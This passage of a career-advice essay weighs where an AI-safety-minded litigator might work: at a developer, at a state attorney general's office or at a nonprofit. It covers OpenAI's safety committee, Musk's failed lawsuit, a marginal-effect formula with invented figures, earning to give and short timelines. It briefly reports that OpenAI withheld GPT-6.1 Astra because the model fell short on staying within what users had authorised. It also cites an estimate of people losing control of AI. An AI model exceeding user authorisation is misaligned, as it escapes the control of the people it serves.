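In November 2025, Kolter said the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had added safeguards. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI has since slowed down several times. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, it paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee could have required any of these steps, but there seems to be no public evidence that it did.

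A veto can work without being used, because staff may delay a model they expect the committee to refuse. So the lack of a known veto is only weak evidence that the committee has no effect.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked at the US government's AI institute, joined the foundation's board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to satisfy the agreements' requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about seven weeks before the deadline. The coalition had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, which Christiano clearly has. It had also asked for full-time staff for the committee, whose members are part-time directors.

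California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't rely on this agreement.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves from a charity. He wanted well over $100 billion and Sam Altman's removal, and by the time of the trial he also wanted the restructuring reversed. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine in Oakland took less than two hours to reject his claims unanimously, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once.

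Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that any harm to him had happened before cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explains. Musk promised to appeal. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal by his company xAI, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

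Musk could afford almost any lawyer, but his claims were filed too late, and no lawyer could change that. An ordinary lawyer who had filed them in time might have achieved more.

### Who made the difference

Without the attorneys general, OpenAI would probably have carried out something close to its December plan, because the judge had refused Musk's request to block it and the nonprofits had no power to block it themselves. This is good evidence that the two offices mattered, but much weaker evidence about whether another lawyer on their staff would have mattered, because Jennings had outside counsel as well as her own staff.

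The advocates' effect is harder to judge. Delaware's review began six months before the coalition's first letter, so they can't have caused it. The October terms address much of what the May letter complained about, including the directors' duties and the attorneys general's loss of oversight. But any experienced Delaware company lawyer would know that a public benefit corporation's directors have to balance purpose against profit, so the attorneys general's own lawyers might have raised the same points. The coalition probably helped most in May, when a busy office could easily have taken OpenAI's announcement as a concession and moved on.

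OpenAI's lawyers are the hardest to assess because their advice is confidential. If Hwang had turned down his job, OpenAI would have found another deputy general counsel to negotiate. But someone in the legal department may have told executives early on that the attorneys general would never accept the December plan, and that advice could have mattered more than both open letters.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to compromise. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had agreed to a $40 billion investment round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. The deadline gave the attorneys general leverage that didn't come from any lawyer's work.

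Even complete records might not settle who deserves the credit. If either attorney general could have forced the changes alone, then neither the California nor the Delaware office made a difference by itself, because the other would have got the same result without it, although together they changed the outcome. If the attorneys general would have accepted the May plan had the coalition not explained its flaws, then both they and the coalition were necessary, since the coalition had no power without them, and each can claim all the credit. The public evidence is consistent with both accounts, and nearly everyone who gives one has an interest in it.

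### A formula for marginal effect

A lawyer choosing a job has to estimate their own marginal effect, which is the difference they would make compared with what would have happened otherwise. It can be written as:

marginal effect = chance × importance × difference − harm

- **Chance** is the probability that the job gives its holder a real say in a decision about serious harm.
- **Importance** is how much that decision matters for safety.
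- **Difference** is how much likelier a good outcome is with this lawyer in the job than with the next-best hire, or with nobody if the job would stay empty.
- **Harm** is the damage this lawyer does by making the employer stronger, again compared with the next-best hire.

People easily forget to compare a lawyer's work with what a replacement would have done. A litigator who dismisses the harm of defending a company because someone else would have done it anyway can't then take full credit for every improvement in safety. If the replacement would do exactly the same work, the litigator adds neither good nor harm.

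The table below applies the formula to three years in each of the litigator's jobs. All the numbers are invented. On the importance scale, a decision about whether to release a dangerous model scores 100.

| Offer | Chance | Importance | Difference | Harm | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, litigation | 20% | 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attorney general | 16% | 80 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
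| Nonprofit | 5% | 80 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The developer comes last mainly because the litigator differs so little from the lawyer it would otherwise hire, even though the developer's decisions matter most and its lawyers are more likely to have a say in them.

Nobody can measure any of these quantities precisely enough to settle the ranking, because small changes reverse it. If the nonprofit's chance of influence were 7% instead of 5%, its total would rise to about 3.2 and it would come first. If the attorney general's runner-up were better, so that the difference between the two candidates was 0.15, the state's total would fall to about 1.7, behind the nonprofit's.

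The developer's rank depends mainly on how much the lawyer differs from the next-best hire. If that difference is 0.20, the developer ties with the attorney general, and if it is 0.30, the developer scores 5.0 and easily ranks first. Removing all the harm would raise the developer's score only to 2.0, which is still last. So with these numbers, someone worried about helping a dangerous company has more reason to find out who else would take the job than to study the company's ethics.

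The role matters as much. Suppose the developer instead offers the litigator its regulatory job, which raises the chance of a real say to 50% and lowers the harm to 0.5. The total is then 4.5, higher than for any of the original offers, even if the difference from the next-best hire stays at 0.10.

### Whether someone else would do the job

80,000 Hours used to put great weight on "replaceability", the idea that the good a person does by taking a job is only what they add beyond whoever would otherwise have had it. In 2015 it said it had exaggerated the point. Employers who can't find a good enough candidate often leave a job empty. If they do have a runner-up, that person does something else, which may also be valuable.

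The runner-up's next job can matter a lot. Suppose the litigator takes the attorney general's job and the runner-up, who also cares about AI safety, goes to the nonprofit, which had found nobody else. Both useful jobs are then filled because of the litigator's choice. The runner-up for the developer's job is more likely to be an ordinary commercial litigator who goes on to defend a bank, which adds no further benefit.

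For the same reason, though, the litigator might make more difference at the developer than their legal skill alone suggests. An equally talented replacement who didn't care about AI risk would never argue for a firmer safety framework or send an injury claim to the researchers, whereas almost every applicant to the nonprofit would care. The developer's low score in the table therefore depends on the assumption that a company litigator's motives don't much affect their work, which seems right for copyright suits but wrong for regulatory work.

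The litigator can find out some of this before accepting. A hiring manager will often say how long the job has been open and whether there is another finalist. If it has been open for eight months, the employer may badly need the litigator, or the boss may be terrible, so it also helps to ask the last person who held the job.

In a survey of AI safety leaders, advocacy ranked as the area most short of resources. This gives some reason to favour the nonprofit, but not a strong one. Leaders of a small field may share blind spots, and some of them run advocacy groups. "Advocacy" also includes lobbying, research and media work, so the field might lack money or campaigners but have enough litigators.

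Vacancies alone are a poor guide to where lawyers are needed. The Justice Department branch that lost well over half its lawyers has many vacancies, and a good litigator would make a large difference there. But that difference would be harmful if superiors assigned the lawyer to challenge state AI safety laws.

### Pay and giving

Developers pay lawyers much more than governments and nonprofits generally do. The lower pay shrinks the pool of applicants for government and nonprofit jobs, so a strong candidate who accepts one is harder to replace. A lawyer who works for a developer, however, can donate part of the higher salary.

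Suppose the nonprofit would pay the litigator $140,000 and OpenAI would pay $260,000, about the middle of its advertised range. The litigator could join OpenAI, live on what the nonprofit would have paid and give away roughly the other $120,000 a year, since most of the gift would be tax-deductible. The gift would cover most of another lawyer's salary, but not the added rent, insurance and benefits.

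The litigator could donate more by working at a large law firm. In 2025 many of the largest American firms paid eighth-year associates $435,000 plus a $115,000 bonus. Someone who earned that and lived on $140,000 could give about $400,000 a year, enough to pay nearly three nonprofit lawyers. On those figures, the litigator would have to be worth three ordinary hires to justify joining the nonprofit instead of donating to it.

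That could be true if the nonprofit has money and can't find experienced people. Three recent graduates can't replace one lawyer who knows how to question a hostile engineer under oath. Money for AI safety may also become easier to find, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth and the company is now publicly traded. But a nonprofit that sues Anthropic might not want that money, and would find a donor with no connection to any developer particularly useful.

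The simplest test is to ask the nonprofit's director whether they would prefer the litigator or the donation. It helps to name a real sum, because directors have an incentive to be polite to a candidate. The calculation also depends on the litigator continuing to give for years while colleagues buy houses, and many people stop giving.

### Short timelines

A lawyer who expects the most dangerous period to come soon should usually take a useful job now instead of spending years preparing for a better one. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk that AI capabilities accelerate quickly and people permanently lose control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers are his own beliefs and don't come from a precise model. He also thinks fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years.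 Many other experts expect dangerous systems much later, or not at all.

He estimates 4 points of risk in the first year and 11 over the following two, which still allows a rough comparison. If those 11 points are spread evenly, a lawyer who spends the first two years preparing can work to reduce only 5.5 of the 15 points. Over the three years, preparing is better than starting immediately only if it makes the lawyer about 2.7 times as effective. Few jobs would do that for a lawyer who already has ten years' experience.

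This leaves out any good the lawyer does while preparing, and all risk after the third year. Counting either would strengthen the case for preparation. It also assumes that legal work reduces risk only in the year a lawyer does it, but a rule written in 2027 can still protect people in 2029, which is a reason to start early. Someone who thinks the main danger is 15 years away can safely spend two years learning, as long as conflict-of-interest rules still let them do the later job.

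Timelines also affect which work to choose within each job. A lawsuit that takes five years to set a precedent is of little use to someone who fears that AI could become dangerous by 2028, while a release review or an incident-reporting deadline can change a company's behaviour within weeks. Delaware's review of OpenAI took just over a year, and a request for a preliminary injunction can be quicker. A lawyer who shares Christiano's worry should ask each employer what it expects to finish in the next 12 months.

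### The personal facts that matter most

How much a lawyer adds over the next-best hire depends partly on seniority. A litigator with ten years' experience can run part of a state's case, and a small nonprofit may have nobody else who could take a case to trial. A new graduate is easier to replace in all three places and needs good supervision, which a five-person nonprofit may not have time to give. Whitmer was already a law-firm partner when he founded LASST, and officials probably take a letter more seriously when its author could also win in court.

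A lawyer who is good at drafting and enjoys arguing over the definition of a reportable incident would do well as a developer's regulatory counsel, as a rule-writer in New York or as a nonprofit lawyer who comments on bills. A lawyer who is best at cross-examination will waste much of that talent at a developer, where outside firms conduct most trials. The attorney general's office is the most natural choice for that lawyer, provided it has AI cases to bring.

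How well a lawyer copes with disagreement matters most at a developer, where nearly all the safety value of the job comes from occasionally telling colleagues something they don't want to hear. A person who hates conflict will do this less and less, and will then add little that the runner-up for the job wouldn't. The employer's tolerance of disagreement is hard to judge from outside. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 warned its board and safety committee that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking up. OpenAI answered that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an applicant can ask current staff for an example of someone who objected to a launch and was later promoted.

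Dissent is also easier for people with savings. A lawyer with a year's living costs in the bank can refuse to approve a misleading report without worrying about how to pay the mortgage. The same money would let them join a nonprofit whose main grant runs out in 18 months. Shares in a developer are a poor substitute, because the lawyer may not be allowed to sell them when cash is needed, and an accident that leads the lawyer to resign could also lower the share price.
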